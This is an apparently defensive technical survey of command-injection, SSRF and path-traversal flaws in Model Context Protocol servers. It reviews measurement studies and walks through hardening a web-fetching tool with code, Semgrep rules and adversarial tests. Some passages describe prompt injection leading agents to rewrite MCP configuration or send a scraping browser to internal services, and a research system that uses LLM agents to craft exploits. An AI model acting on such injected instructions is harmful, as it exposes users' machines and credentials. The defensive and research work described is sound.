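Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now says that the STDIO transport is not a sandbox and that a malicious server can run any code once a client has started it. That is true, but it concerns servers that the client has chosen to run, whereas in most of OX's cases the problem was that a stranger had chosen what to run.

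Anthropic is also no longer solely responsible for the protocol. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX got in touch. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, sets up a security group with two facilitators from Anthropic. The group covers process isolation for STDIO and ways for clients to verify the programs they start, among other things. The charter lists where to handle supply-chain integrity as an open question.

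The specification's July revision, its largest since launch, kept the way STDIO starts servers. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints, the opposite of what OX wanted.

### Refusing commands from remote users

An application on a shared server can refuse to take a command from anyone who connects to it. The server has to enforce this rule when it processes the request. Letta's settings page had no STDIO option, but a user could still reach the feature by editing the request. If the server accepts a name and a web address and rejects every other field, an edited request can't supply a command.

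The rule prevents users from adding their own local servers. This seems a small loss for most hosted products, and OX notes that STDIO servers usually weren't part of the original design. A product whose purpose is to run users' code can't adopt the rule and has to isolate each user's processes instead.

### Choosing a server by identifier

If users need several local servers, the application can let them choose from a list. Cantina recommends a catalogue in which the user selects an approved server's identifier and the application looks up the command:

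```python
SERVERS = {
    "weather": StdioServerParameters(
        command="/opt/tools/bin/python",
        args=["/opt/tools/weather_server.py"],
        env={"UNITS": "metric"}),
    "tickets": StdioServerParameters(
        command="/opt/tools/bin/node",
        args=["/opt/tools/tickets/index.js"]),
}

def find_server(server_id: str) -> StdioServerParameters:
    if server_id not in SERVERS:
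        raise ValueError("Unknown server")
    return SERVERS[server_id]
```

The user's value selects a command but never becomes part of one. If somebody submits `npx` or the path of a program, the lookup fails. Like the allowlist for `sort` in the shop's search tool, the check works because the developer knows what every permitted value does.

The definitions also have to fix the values of environment variables. Some variables can make a program load extra code before it starts, and `PATH` affects which program a short name such as `python` refers to, which is why the example gives full paths.

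Some servers need a value from the user, such as the folder the server may read. Each value needs its own validation rule, and the developer has to check how the server interprets it.

Someone has to review each new server before adding it to the catalogue, and users have to wait for that review. Cantina advises against commands that fetch a package's latest version at every start, because the code can change after the review. But if the catalogue specifies an exact version, someone has to update it when a security fix appears.

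Server entries copied from a public directory still need review. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories, and nine published it. TechTalks reports that GitHub rejected it and that Cline, a coding agent with its own directory, did not respond.

The model also must not be able to edit the catalogue. Otherwise, prompt injection can add a server with a new identifier, and the lookup will accept it. Cursor had this kind of flaw, and according to Cantina, the fix stopped the agent from changing MCP configuration files without approval.

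### Asking the user

A fixed catalogue doesn't suit a code editor, whose users expect to install any server they like, so the protocol relies on user consent instead. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed rules for clients that install servers with one click, and these became part of the standard. Before running anything, the client must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. The client must show the whole command because an attacker could otherwise hide the harmful part beyond the edge of a small window.

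The proposal dates from July 2025, nine months before OX's disclosure. It wouldn't have helped most of the hosted products, because there the attacker submits the command and would also approve it.

Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands and that attackers can make commands look legitimate. Even displaying the command accurately may not be enough. For example, `npx weather-tools` shows which package will run but not what its code does, and most users have no practical way to inspect that code.

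Approval can also become outdated. Hirschberg recommends the approach of direnv, a program that loads settings for each project folder. direnv ties approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so any edit triggers a new request for approval. This would reveal an agent's change to an MCP configuration, but not a change to the package that npx downloads, unless the configuration also specified an exact version or, better, a hash of the package.

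Hirschberg also explains that this has become more urgent because tools that run commands from configuration files assume a person has reviewed the file, but an agent can now write one in response to a web page. A separate dialogue that shows the command restores some of that review but interrupts the user.

### Limiting what the server can do

A sandbox helps even if the wrong program starts, because it restricts the files and networks the program can reach. Bustan says that a server that needs one remote service should be able to contact only that service, and that the same applies to files. This is easy for the weather server, which needs one website and none of the user's documents.

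Other local servers are harder to confine. People often install them so that a model can work with their files, their editor or a local database. Each of these needs an exception to the sandbox's rules, and a sandbox with access to the whole home folder protects little of value. Setting up a sandbox also takes effort on every operating system the application supports.

Some vendors rejected OX's reports because their products already ran the code in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps attackers away from other users' data, but notes that attackers can still mine cryptocurrency on the vendor's machines or send traffic through them. A hosted service therefore also needs limits on computing time and network access.

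A simpler measure is to pass fewer secrets to the server. By default, ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, gives a new server only a small set of environment variables and any that the developer adds. API keys in the application's environment then don't reach the server automatically, but the server can still read keys stored in files unless something else blocks access.

### Using a remote server instead

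The last option is to run the server elsewhere and connect over HTTP, so that the application doesn't start a program. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends this when several people share a server, because STDIO is designed for a single trusted caller. Over HTTP, the server can require callers to log in and can give each one different permissions.

Someone then has to host the server, keep it running and manage its accounts. It can't easily work with files on the user's computer, and whoever operates it sees the data that users send. The last two drawbacks don't matter for a weather service, but they might for a tool that searches private notes.

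The application also has to accept a web address instead of a command. This change is worthwhile, but a user of a hosted application could enter the address of a machine on the application's internal network, so the client needs the same checks and connection pinning as any tool that fetches URLs. The client also has to open sign-in links safely, which mcp-remote failed to do.

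## How common these flaws are in published tool servers

The cases so far became public because someone examined a particular product, so they can't show how many other servers have the same flaws. Several research teams have tried to measure this since 2025, and their results range from about 0.3% of servers to more than a third, mainly because they counted different things.

### Searching code for risky functions

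The simplest method is to search source code for the names of certain functions. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected server listings from six online directories between July and September 2025. They discarded about half as placeholders, abandoned projects or other low-value entries, then searched the code of the remaining 8,060 servers.

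| Functions that | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Make network requests | Over 2,700 | 34% |
| Run text as code, such as `eval` | 1,482 | 18% |
| Run operating-system commands | About 1,410 | 17% |

The figure of 1,410 counts servers that refer to system commands, whether or not they are vulnerable. It includes servers whose tools always run the same command, as well as those that insert a caller's text into a shell command. The search also covered functions that start programs without a shell. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't necessarily mean anyone is exploiting the code. Their overall total is also unclear, because they count 4,095 servers with at least one sensitive function, or 51%, but the paper's introduction gives 11.2%.

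Removing shells can only help servers that run commands, so the count still puts a rough ceiling of about one in six on the share of servers that could benefit. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a search for function names can miss commands that a library such as GitPython starts.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, looked for actual flaws with a program called MCPInspect. It uses the code scanner Semgrep to find dangerous patterns, then checks whether a match lies within a tool's code. It flagged 833 servers in four registries, 377 of them on mcp.so. The 833 is the sum of the four registries' totals, so a server listed in several may be counted more than once.

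Li and Gao read the code of 41 of the 377 servers and found four false alarms, which gives a precision of 90.24%. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be between 77% and 96%. They didn't measure how many vulnerable servers MCPInspect missed. They report that 4.44% of servers on mcp.so are vulnerable, which is 377 divided by 8,484, but they describe the 8,484 as the number of extracted tools, not servers.

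Hasan and colleagues found a similar figure, with general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, as reported in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### Tracing an argument to a dangerous function

Taint analysis checks whether a caller's value can reach a dangerous function. The analyst defines the sources, where untrusted values enter a program, and the sinks, the functions where such values could do harm. The analysis marks every value from a source as tainted, along with anything the program builds from it. It removes the mark when a value passes through a sanitiser, a step that makes the value safe. If a tainted value can reach a sink, the analysis reports the route.

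```js
function drawMap({ city, size }) {       // sources
  const file = city + ".png";            // tainted, because city is
  const width = Number(size);            // a sanitiser
  exec(`convert map.png -resize ${width} ${file}`);   // a sink
}
```

Here the analysis would report `city`. It would not report `size` if its rules recognise that `Number` can only produce a number.

Sun and colleagues used this method on 39,884 repositories of MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their system, VIPER-MCP, checks for command injection, SSRF and path traversal, in which a value makes a program access a file outside the intended folder. A second pass identifies the tool that contains each route.

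VIPER-MCP then tests the route on a running server. One model writes a request in ordinary language, and an agent turns it into a tool call. Code added to the server records whether the attacker's value reaches the sink. If it doesn't, the system revises the request and tries again. A server called context-sync took eight rounds, because the agent kept escaping the quotation mark that the attack needed.

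In the main scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect. They confirmed 106 new flaws, and 67 had received CVE identifiers by the time of the paper. An appendix lists 66 entries by type:

| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Command injection | 34 |
| Path traversal | 23 |
| SSRF | 8 |
| SSRF and path traversal | 1 |

VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws. It missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, or 7.7%. That figure understates its miss rate on flaws found by other people, because 67 of the 130 were VIPER-MCP's own discoveries. The ten it missed had flaws of types it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so they must all have been among the other 63, a miss rate of 16%. Two existing scanners that don't trace values through code missed 64% and 73% of the 130.

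The number of confirmed flaws also depends on the models that carry out the attack. With GPT-5.4, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers. With combinations of five other models, it succeeded on 0 to 88. The lowest results came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly refused to write the attacks.

The 106 flaws amount to at most 0.3% of the repositories. This is a low estimate of how many are vulnerable, because some servers depend on outside services and so couldn't run in the test environment. The method also misses flaws that an attacker could exploit by calling the server directly but that an agent would not trigger.

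### Checking a model's findings by hand

In TrendAI's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini read more than 19,000 open-source repositories and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass removed obvious errors and left just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They reviewed those 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

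The last agent was therefore correct about 21% of the time. In more than half of the 438 cases, it ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database when the tool already allowed such changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

TrendAI estimates that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable flaw, with a central estimate of about 770. The calculation mistakenly multiplies the number of repositories by 4.1%, which is the share of sampled findings that were confirmed as flaws (93). Applying 4.1% to the 15,000 findings instead gives about 610 flaws, possibly in fewer repositories, since one repository can contain several. The true number could also be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected.

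TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* combines the earlier findings with directory data for 9,695 servers. It reports "confirmed security issues" in 2,259 of them, or 23%, not counting servers that only lacked authentication. It lists 4,982 issues, far more than the 93 that people had confirmed, so most are probably unreviewed findings from the models. The average number of issues per server barely varied with the server's popularity or whether a directory had verified it.

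### Testing servers on the internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead of source code. In four scans during July 2026, Padilla identified 640 MCP servers on the public internet and audited 414 of them. The audit program sent test values to the servers' tools and looked for signs of a flaw, such as a revealing error message or an unusual delay. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories.

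The paper gives the number of servers with findings in each category, including 38 for command injection (which also includes SQL injection) and 29 for SSRF. Padilla says to treat these counts as estimates. The paper doesn't break down the 68 advisories by type.

Some of the evidence is indirect. Padilla considers SSRF confirmed in one server because a request to the cloud metadata address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address. The difference suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that the metadata service answered. Padilla retrieved no credentials.

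The 414 servers are probably less secure than average. Padilla left out servers that refused the test requests, and those are likely to have better protection. The results are also hard to repeat, because 193 of the 464 servers in the third scan had disappeared three days later.

According to *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY*, BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed servers in early 2026 and found 36.7% "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF. The post doesn't explain how BlueRock decided this, and the only attack it mentions is the one on MarkItDown, in which BlueRock's researchers obtained cloud credentials.

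BlueRock's figure is close to the 34% of servers in which Guo and colleagues found network functions, and about five times the 7% in which Padilla found signs of SSRF. It may therefore be closer to the share of servers that can fetch an address than to the share an attacker could exploit. Without BlueRock's criteria, the safest interpretation is that the figure is the share of servers that need checking.

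### Why the percentages differ

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Result | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Code of 8,060 servers | A function that runs system commands | 17% | Not measured |
| Li and Gao | Code of servers on mcp.so | A dangerous pattern within a tool | 4.44% | 4 of 41 were false alarms |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | An attack with an observable effect | 106 flaws | No false alarms on 130 safe servers; 10 of 130 vulnerable ones missed |
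| TrendAI | 2,287 findings by a model | A flaw confirmed by hand | 93 flaws | Rejected findings not reviewed |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | A flaw serious enough to report | 68 advisories | Not measured |
| BlueRock, in *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* | Over 7,000 public servers | "Potentially vulnerable" to SSRF | 36.7% | Not given |

A developer might publish the code of a tool that fetches any address it receives, but run it only on a laptop. Guo and colleagues would count the tool because it makes network requests. Sun and colleagues would count it only if their agent could make it send a forged request with a visible result. Padilla's and BlueRock's scans would miss it because it isn't on the internet. If companies run the same code on public servers, one repository may lead to many vulnerable servers.

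None of these figures measures the risk to a typical user, because a server that nobody has installed counts as much as one with thousands of users.

### What removing shells would prevent

Two surveys classify the flaws their researchers confirmed by type. In Sun and colleagues' list, 34 of 66 entries (52%) are command injection. In TrendAI's hand-checked sample, SQL injection is the most common type at 26%, followed by remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%. TrendAI says the remote code execution often came from command injection in tools that wrap well-known command-line programs.

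The gap between 52% and 22.5% seems to come mostly from what each team looked for. VIPER-MCP doesn't check for SQL injection or failed logins, so command injection makes up more of its total. If we count only path traversal and flaws that let an attacker run commands or code, the second group makes up 60% in Sun and colleagues' list and 54% in TrendAI's sample.

TrendAI's larger, mostly unreviewed collection also points to the lower figure. Command injection accounts for 476 (23%) of its 2,090 findings about commands, files, SSRF, SQL or code injection.

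Removing every shell would therefore probably prevent about a fifth of all confirmed flaws, and about half of the flaws of the three types that VIPER-MCP covers. These estimates are very uncertain because TrendAI's percentage is based on only about 21 flaws, and Sun and colleagues' list omits 40 of their 106 flaws. Depending on what those 40 are, command injection could make up 32% to 70% of the 106.

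Some flaws in these categories would remain even if servers avoided shell commands. VIPER-MCP's command injection category covers functions such as `execFile`, so some of the 34 entries may not involve a shell. TrendAI's category can include code that runs inside the tool. Li and Gao describe an example, a chart-drawing server that passes its argument to Python's `eval`.

At least nine of the 34 servers with command injection are named after command-line programs, including Docker, Semgrep and the writing checker Vale. The obvious repair for most of them is an argument list, which Sun and colleagues consider the strongest defence in their survey. But a value in an argument list can still act as an option, as in `git_diff`.

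The flaws that would remain are mostly path traversal, SSRF and SQL injection. Sun and colleagues found a path traversal flaw in lanhu-mcp, whose `lanhu_say` tool takes a URL, reads a project ID from its query and uses the ID in a file path. The tool doesn't check that the ID is a number, so an attacker can replace it with a path to another folder. The URL is still well formed and no shell is involved. Requiring the ID to contain only digits would fix the flaw.

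Counting flaws understates the benefit of removing shells, because command injection is often the most damaging type of flaw. In bytebot, it gave an attacker full control of the container, while many path traversal flaws only let an attacker read files.

These estimates leave out tools that are meant to run commands, which Sun and colleagues don't count as vulnerable. Judging by names and descriptions, Padilla found 687 such tools on public servers that required no login.

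A better estimate would need a random sample of confirmed flaws, with a record of which function received each value and whether a shell interpreted it. Sun and colleagues hide the CVE numbers in their list but name the repositories, so someone could answer much of the question by reading the code of the 34 servers.

### How often existing checks failed

None of the surveys reports how often servers were vulnerable despite validating a value. Two of the methods tend to miss such servers. Li and Gao confirmed a flaw only if the argument reached the dangerous function without any validation. VIPER-MCP treats URL validation as a defence, so it might have missed LangChain's redirect flaws.

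TrendAI comes closest to measuring how often protections exist but fail. It attributes the SQL injection flaws to failed protections and says the authentication bypasses (7.5%) show that some servers implemented authentication incorrectly. Together, these make up about a third of the 93 confirmed flaws. TrendAI doesn't describe the individual protections, so it isn't clear how many were input checks or why they failed.

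Use of a validation library is only weak evidence that a server is safe from injection. Guo and colleagues found that Python and TypeScript servers often use pydantic and Zod, and they regard this as a safeguard against injection. But Snyk's npm tool used Zod and was still vulnerable. To measure how well validation works, a survey would have to compare each validation rule with what the tool does with the value afterwards.

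## The principles applied to a web-fetching tool

A tool named `fetch_url`, which gives a model the text of a web page, could have nearly every flaw in the earlier cases. Official guidance exists for each of its defences, but it is spread across separate documents. In July 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI issued an alert on command injection after attackers had exploited such flaws in network equipment (CISA, 2024). OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice for developers, covers command injection and SSRF in different guides. The Model Context Protocol has a page of security best practices. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published its own advice, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026).

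The code below is pseudocode in the style of Python. `refuse` ends the call and returns an error message to the model.

### A narrow purpose

```python
def fetch_url(url: str) -> str:
    """Return the text of one public web page."""
```

The caller chooses only the address. A more general tool might also accept a method, headers and a file name for saving the result, each of which an attacker could exploit. For example, a caller who controlled the method and headers could obtain the session token that protects Amazon's newer metadata service. CodeGuard, a set of security rules for coding agents that Glama displays, recommends single-purpose tools and warns developers not to rely on the model for validation. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026) likewise requires servers to treat every tool argument as untrusted, but it isn't binding because it was an individual's draft for the internet's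 standards body and expired on 3 December 2026.

If the tool serves only one API, it doesn't need to accept a URL at all:

```python
def get_forecast(city_id: str) -> str:
    if not re.fullmatch("[0-9]{1,8}", city_id):
        refuse("city_id must have 1 to 8 digits")
    return get_text("https://api.weather.example/v1/forecast/" + city_id)
```

Here the developer sets the scheme, the host and most of the path, so the caller can't choose a destination. A copy of OWASP's *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* treats an allowlist as workable when an application contacts only services its developers know, and a fixed hostname is an allowlist with one entry. It also recommends patterns only for values with a simple format, such as a postal code, and libraries for anything more complex. The developer can therefore check a city number with a pattern but would need a parser for a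 URL.

The code uses `fullmatch` because the pattern has to match the whole value. With Python's `re.match`, the same pattern would accept any text after the first digit. A copy of OWASP's *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* recommends that such a pattern also set a maximum length, as this one does.

### One parse and one scheme

A general web reader has to accept URLs, so its next defence is a function that parses and checks them:

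```python
def check_url(text, base=None):
    if len(text) > 2000:
        refuse("The address is too long")
    target = parse_url(text, base)      # the HTTP library's own parser
    if target.scheme != "https":
        refuse("Use an address that begins with https")
    if target.port != 443 or target.username or target.password:
        refuse("Leave out the port, username and password")
    return target                       # later code uses only this value
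```

MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests making parsing a distinct layer between raw input and a program's internal data, because parsing code scattered through a program can be inconsistent. `check_url` is that layer, and the HTTP library receives the parsed value without parsing the text again. An attacker therefore can't exploit two parsers that extract different hosts from the same URL.

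The scheme rule stops `file:` addresses, which let callers of MarkItDown read the disk. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) recommends allowlists for the scheme, the port and the destination. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should require HTTPS for sign-in addresses in production. A web-fetching tool that applies the same rule loses only a few old sites, and a model that tries an `http` address can see from the error message what to change. The rule against usernames mainly helps the person who approves the call, who might read `https://example.com@other.example/` as an address at `example.com`.

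`check_url` allows ampersands and dollar signs. Model Context Protocol tells clients to reject sign-in URLs with special characters that a shell could interpret, but most sign-in links contain ampersands, so a client that followed this rule literally would reject them. The same page forbids opening URLs through a shell, and a client that follows that rule doesn't need to reject these characters. GitHub (2022) describes a similar problem with email addresses, whose standards are so flexible that a valid address can contain a malicious payload.

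MDN's *Input validation* distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks a value's form, from semantic validation, which checks its meaning. `check_url` is almost entirely syntactic. It checks that the value is an ordinary web address, but not whether the tool should visit it.

### A destination on the public internet

OWASP and the Model Context Protocol guidance disagree about how to restrict destinations. OWASP advises, "Do not mitigate SSRF via the use of a deny list", because attackers have tools for bypassing denylists. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends blocking private and reserved address ranges, which is a denylist. `fetch_url` can't use an allowlist of hosts because it is a general web reader.

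The two positions are closer than they look if the tool tests IP addresses instead of text. A URL can represent `127.0.0.1` in many ways, but after the DNS lookup only a number remains, and the internet's numbering authority publishes which numbers are public. The tool can therefore permit public addresses and refuse everything else:

```python
def choose_address(host):
    addresses = look_up(host)                  # the only DNS lookup
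    if not addresses or not all(is_public(a) for a in addresses):
        refuse("This address is not available")
    return addresses[0]                        # the client connects here

client = HttpClient(choose_address=choose_address,
                    follow_redirects=False,
                    cookies=False, saved_passwords=False)
```

According to MDN, an allowlist is generally preferable because it refuses values the developer didn't consider, while a denylist lets them through. For example, Model Context Protocol's list of ranges to block omits the addresses from `100.64.0.0` to `100.127.255.255`, which network operators share among their customers. Alibaba Cloud's metadata service is in that range, at `100.100.100.200`, so a developer who copied the list would leave it exposed.

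In Python's `ipaddress` module, `is_private` and `is_global` are both false for addresses in the shared range. A tool that refuses only private addresses would therefore accept `100.100.100.200`. To refuse it, `is_public` should extract any IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 one, then check `is_global`. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write such tests by hand.

`HttpClient` stands for a native HTTP library with connection pinning. It removes the shell, curl's options and the second DNS lookup. Because the address check is part of the client, every request goes through it. In contrast, crewai-tools, a collection of tools for AI agents, checked for private addresses in a separate function, `validate_url`. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, its `SeleniumScrapingTool` never applied that check in versions up to 1.15.28. Prompt injection could therefore send the tool's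 copy of Chrome to internal services.

OWASP has also reclassified SSRF, putting it under broken access control in its 2025 list of the ten main risks to web applications, as Nordic APIs reports. That fits `fetch_url` well, because the important check is whether the caller should be able to reach a machine. Other guidance still describes the defence mainly as checking input. Under a security standard from the UK Department for Education, teams should prevent SSRF by sanitising and validating data and input fields, and OWASP (2024) lists input validation before an allowlist of targets in its advice on preventive controls. A team could follow either one by checking only the text of the URL, but its tool would still connect to a private machine behind a public-looking name.

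### Redirects, size and time

OWASP says to disable redirects. Model Context Protocol lets clients follow them if they validate each new address, which suits a page reader better because so many sites redirect. The main function can do this itself:

```python
def fetch_url(url: str) -> str:
    deadline = now() + 15                  # seconds, for the whole call
    target = check_url(url)
    for _ in range(4):                     # one page, up to three redirects
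        reply = client.get(target, deadline)
        if not reply.is_redirect:
            return read_page(reply, deadline)
        target = check_url(reply.location, base=target)
    refuse("The page redirects too many times")

def read_page(reply, deadline):
    if reply.media_type not in {"text/html", "text/plain"}:
        refuse("The address does not lead to a text page")
    body = b""
    for piece in reply.decompressed_pieces(deadline):
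        body += piece
        if len(body) > 2_000_000:
            refuse("The page is too large")
    return extract_text(body)
```

A redirect may give only a path, such as `/sale`, which the parser completes using `base`. Every new address then gets the same checks as the original.

The deadline covers the whole call. Many HTTP libraries apply their time limit to each wait separately, so a server that sends one byte every few seconds can keep a connection open for hours. The size limit counts bytes after decompression because a small compressed file can expand to fill the machine's memory. The tool can't rely on the `Content-Length` header instead, since a malicious server can put any number in it or leave it out.

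OWASP also says not to send raw responses to clients. A page reader can't fully comply, because its purpose is to return the page, but it can leave out response headers and error details. According to the Model Context Protocol, error messages can reveal an internal network's layout. `fetch_url` therefore returns the same message for a private address as for a nonexistent name, and records the exact reason in the server's log. This makes honest mistakes slightly harder to diagnose for anyone who can't read the log.

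### Credentials for one host

`fetch_url` needs no password, so its client should not have access to any credentials. Some libraries look for them by default. Python's `requests`, for example, checks the `.netrc` file in the user's home folder for a matching login unless the developer turns this off.

`get_forecast` may need an API key. The safest place to add it is a function that looks at the destination of every request:

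```python
def headers_for(target):
    if target.host == "api.weather.example":
        return {"Authorization": "Bearer " + WEATHER_KEY}
    return {}
```

If the weather service redirects to another host, the key is not sent to that host. A remote MCP server also receives a token from each client that connects. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them and passing them on to another API, and there is even less reason for `fetch_url` to send a caller's token to a web page.

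### Limits outside the program

The checks so far all run inside the tool, so a bug in one of them or in the HTTP library could defeat them. The operating system and the network can enforce separate limits.

OWASP's cheat sheet on command injection recommends running applications with the lowest privileges they need, if possible under an account that does a single task. In HexStrike AI, an MCP server for security testing, a semicolon in one of the arguments could start a command with the server's own privileges, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. These were typically the privileges of root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. Under a restricted account, the same flaw would have given an attacker far less control.

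A sandbox can restrict the tool further, and a simple tool needs very few exceptions:

| Resource | What `fetch_url` gets |
|---|---|
| Files | Its own code and the list of certificate authorities, both read-only |
| Other programs | None |
| Network | The outbound proxy only |
| API keys and passwords | None |
| Memory and processor time | A fixed maximum |

NSA names operating system mechanisms for this. AppContainers isolate programs on Windows. On Linux, AppArmor and SELinux control which files and other resources a program can use, and seccomp controls which requests it can make to the operating system's core. `fetch_url` never needs to start another program, so seccomp can refuse requests to start one, and any shell command somebody later adds to the tool will fail.

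A tool that loads pages in Chrome would do much worse in the table, because Chrome starts several processes and writes many files. A browser can read pages that need JavaScript, which is a reason to offer it as a separate tool with its own sandbox.

To restrict network access, OWASP recommends a firewall that refuses traffic by default, and Model Context Protocol suggests an outbound proxy, such as Smokescreen, that blocks internal destinations. NSA also recommends a filtering proxy, but one that allows only specific addresses and access methods. That suits `get_forecast`, which needs to reach only one host, but `fetch_url` needs a proxy that permits the public internet.

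The proxy then has to test the addresses, because `choose_address` no longer controls where the request goes. The firewall should let the tool's machine connect only to the proxy. A browser or new library that ignores the proxy settings then can't connect to anything, and neither can an injected command. This would have contained the flaw in crewai-tools even if nobody had noticed the missing check.

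Few people will set up a proxy for a tool on their own laptop. Running the tool in a container without access to their files is more realistic, although the container can usually still reach other devices on the home network.

Logs help when the other measures have failed. OWASP recommends recording both accepted and blocked connections, and the NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Exact parameters can be sensitive, because a URL may contain a password-reset code or a private document's key. The tool could log only a hash of each URL, but then an investigator could confirm that it fetched a suspected URL but couldn't discover unknown ones. It seems better to keep full URLs in a log that few people can read and delete them after a few weeks.

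### When a program has to run

Suppose users also ask for PDFs, and the best converter is a command-line program. OWASP's cheat sheet and CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* both recommend first trying to avoid commands. The alert recommends using built-in library functions where possible, such as Python's `os.mkdir()` for creating a folder. If there is no suitable function, the developer should pass the program's arguments separately.

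The documents differ on escaping. The cheat sheet lists it as option 2 and argument lists combined with validation as option 3, although the numbers may not be a ranking. OWASP's standard for testing applications allows either argument lists or escaping in requirement *5.3.8 The application protects against OS command injection*. Secure Code Warrior, a company that trains developers, recommends escaping only when no programming interface exists and an allowlist won't work.

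Escaping should be the last resort because the input still goes through a shell. Escaping is also hard to get right, as shown by the clients that opened sign-in links through cmd.exe and PowerShell.

CISA attributes command injection to manufacturers who fail to validate and sanitise input, but its main remedies separate input from commands. For cases where no library function is available, its example is `subprocess.run(["mkdir", user_input])`, after sanitising that it does not specify. This avoids the shell, but `mkdir` would still treat a folder name that begins with a dash as an option. CISA acknowledges in a footnote that even `os.mkdir()` needs a check against path traversal.

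Secure Code Warrior suggests another possibility that the official documents omit, which is to send data through standard input. It works well for the PDF converter:

```python
subprocess.run(["/opt/tools/bin/pdftotext", "-", "-"],
               input=pdf_bytes, capture_output=True, timeout=10)
```

The two hyphens make `pdftotext` read from standard input and write to standard output. The argument list contains no outside input, so no value needs checking for dashes or special characters. A malicious PDF could still exploit a bug in the converter, so the converter should run in its own sandbox.

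When a program accepts a value only as an argument, the developer should keep the program's path and options fixed, put the double-dash separator before the value if the program supports it, and validate the value for how the program will use it. According to GCVE, xidown, a graphical interface for the video downloader yt-dlp, added each URL to the end of the argument list without a separator or a scheme check, so yt-dlp would treat a "URL" that began with a dash as an option. `check_url` alone would have prevented this, because a parsed `https` address can't begin with a dash.

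In a few situations, a shell is hard to avoid. When the remote-login program `ssh` runs a command on another machine, it joins the arguments into one string and sends it to a shell there, even if the local program used an argument list. The developer can often send a fixed command and supply the data through standard input. *Command Injection*, from an online collection of security cheat sheets, suggests passing data in environment variables when neither a library nor an argument list is possible, provided that users can't choose the variables' names. If none of these works, the developer can escape the data for the remote shell.

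### Keeping a shell from coming back

Framelink's server originally used `fetch`, and its developers added the shell command later to solve a problem on corporate networks. The same could happen to `fetch_url`, perhaps through a contributor who doesn't know about these flaws.

CISA recommends rules that run whenever someone proposes a change to the code. For Python, its examples are bans on `os.system`, on `subprocess.run` with a string instead of a list, and on `shell=True`. Semgrep, the company behind the code scanner of that name, explains the idea as giving developers safe patterns to follow instead of searching code for exploitable flaws. A reviewer then doesn't have to work out whether an attacker could reach a particular command. For `fetch_url`, the rule can be stricter than CISA's because the tool should never start a program:

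```yaml
rules:
  - id: fetch-tool-starts-no-programs
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Use the shared HTTP client. This tool must not start programs.
    pattern-either:
      - pattern: os.system(...)
      - pattern: subprocess.$ANY(...)
```

A second rule can forbid any HTTP client except the shared one, since a plain `requests.get` would skip the address test. In a project where other tools start programs, the rule on `shell` should flag every value except `False`, because checking only for `shell=True` would miss `shell=use_shell`.

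Such rules cover only the code they scan. GitPython and the `open` package start programs from inside a library, where a scan of the tool's own files won't find the call. Python can reveal this while the tests run, because it reports an event whenever Python code starts a program:

```python
started = []

def watch(event, args):
    if event in {"subprocess.Popen", "os.system", "os.exec", "os.posix_spawn"}:
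        started.append(event)

sys.addaudithook(watch)     # after each test, the list must still be empty
```

The code records the event and doesn't raise an error, because a function with a fallback might catch the error and carry on.

CISA also recommends aggressive adversarial testing. These tests cover the main failures:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/ana's/search?max=$20&sort=price` | The test server receives the path and query unchanged |
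| A `file:` address | Refusal |
| A hostname with one public and one private address | Refusal before any connection |
| A hostname that gives a private address on the second lookup | One lookup, then a connection to the public address |
| A public page that redirects to a private address | Refusal after the first reply |
| A small compressed page that expands to a gigabyte | Refusal at two megabytes |
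| A page that arrives one byte per second | Refusal after 15 seconds |

The first address is harmless, but it breaks in a Unix shell command whether the developer leaves it unquoted or puts it in single or double quotation marks. It may be the most useful test in the table, because the test fails as soon as somebody pastes the URL into a command. For more unusual addresses, PortSwigger's *URL validation bypass cheat sheet* provides word lists that testers can feed to `check_url` and `choose_address`.

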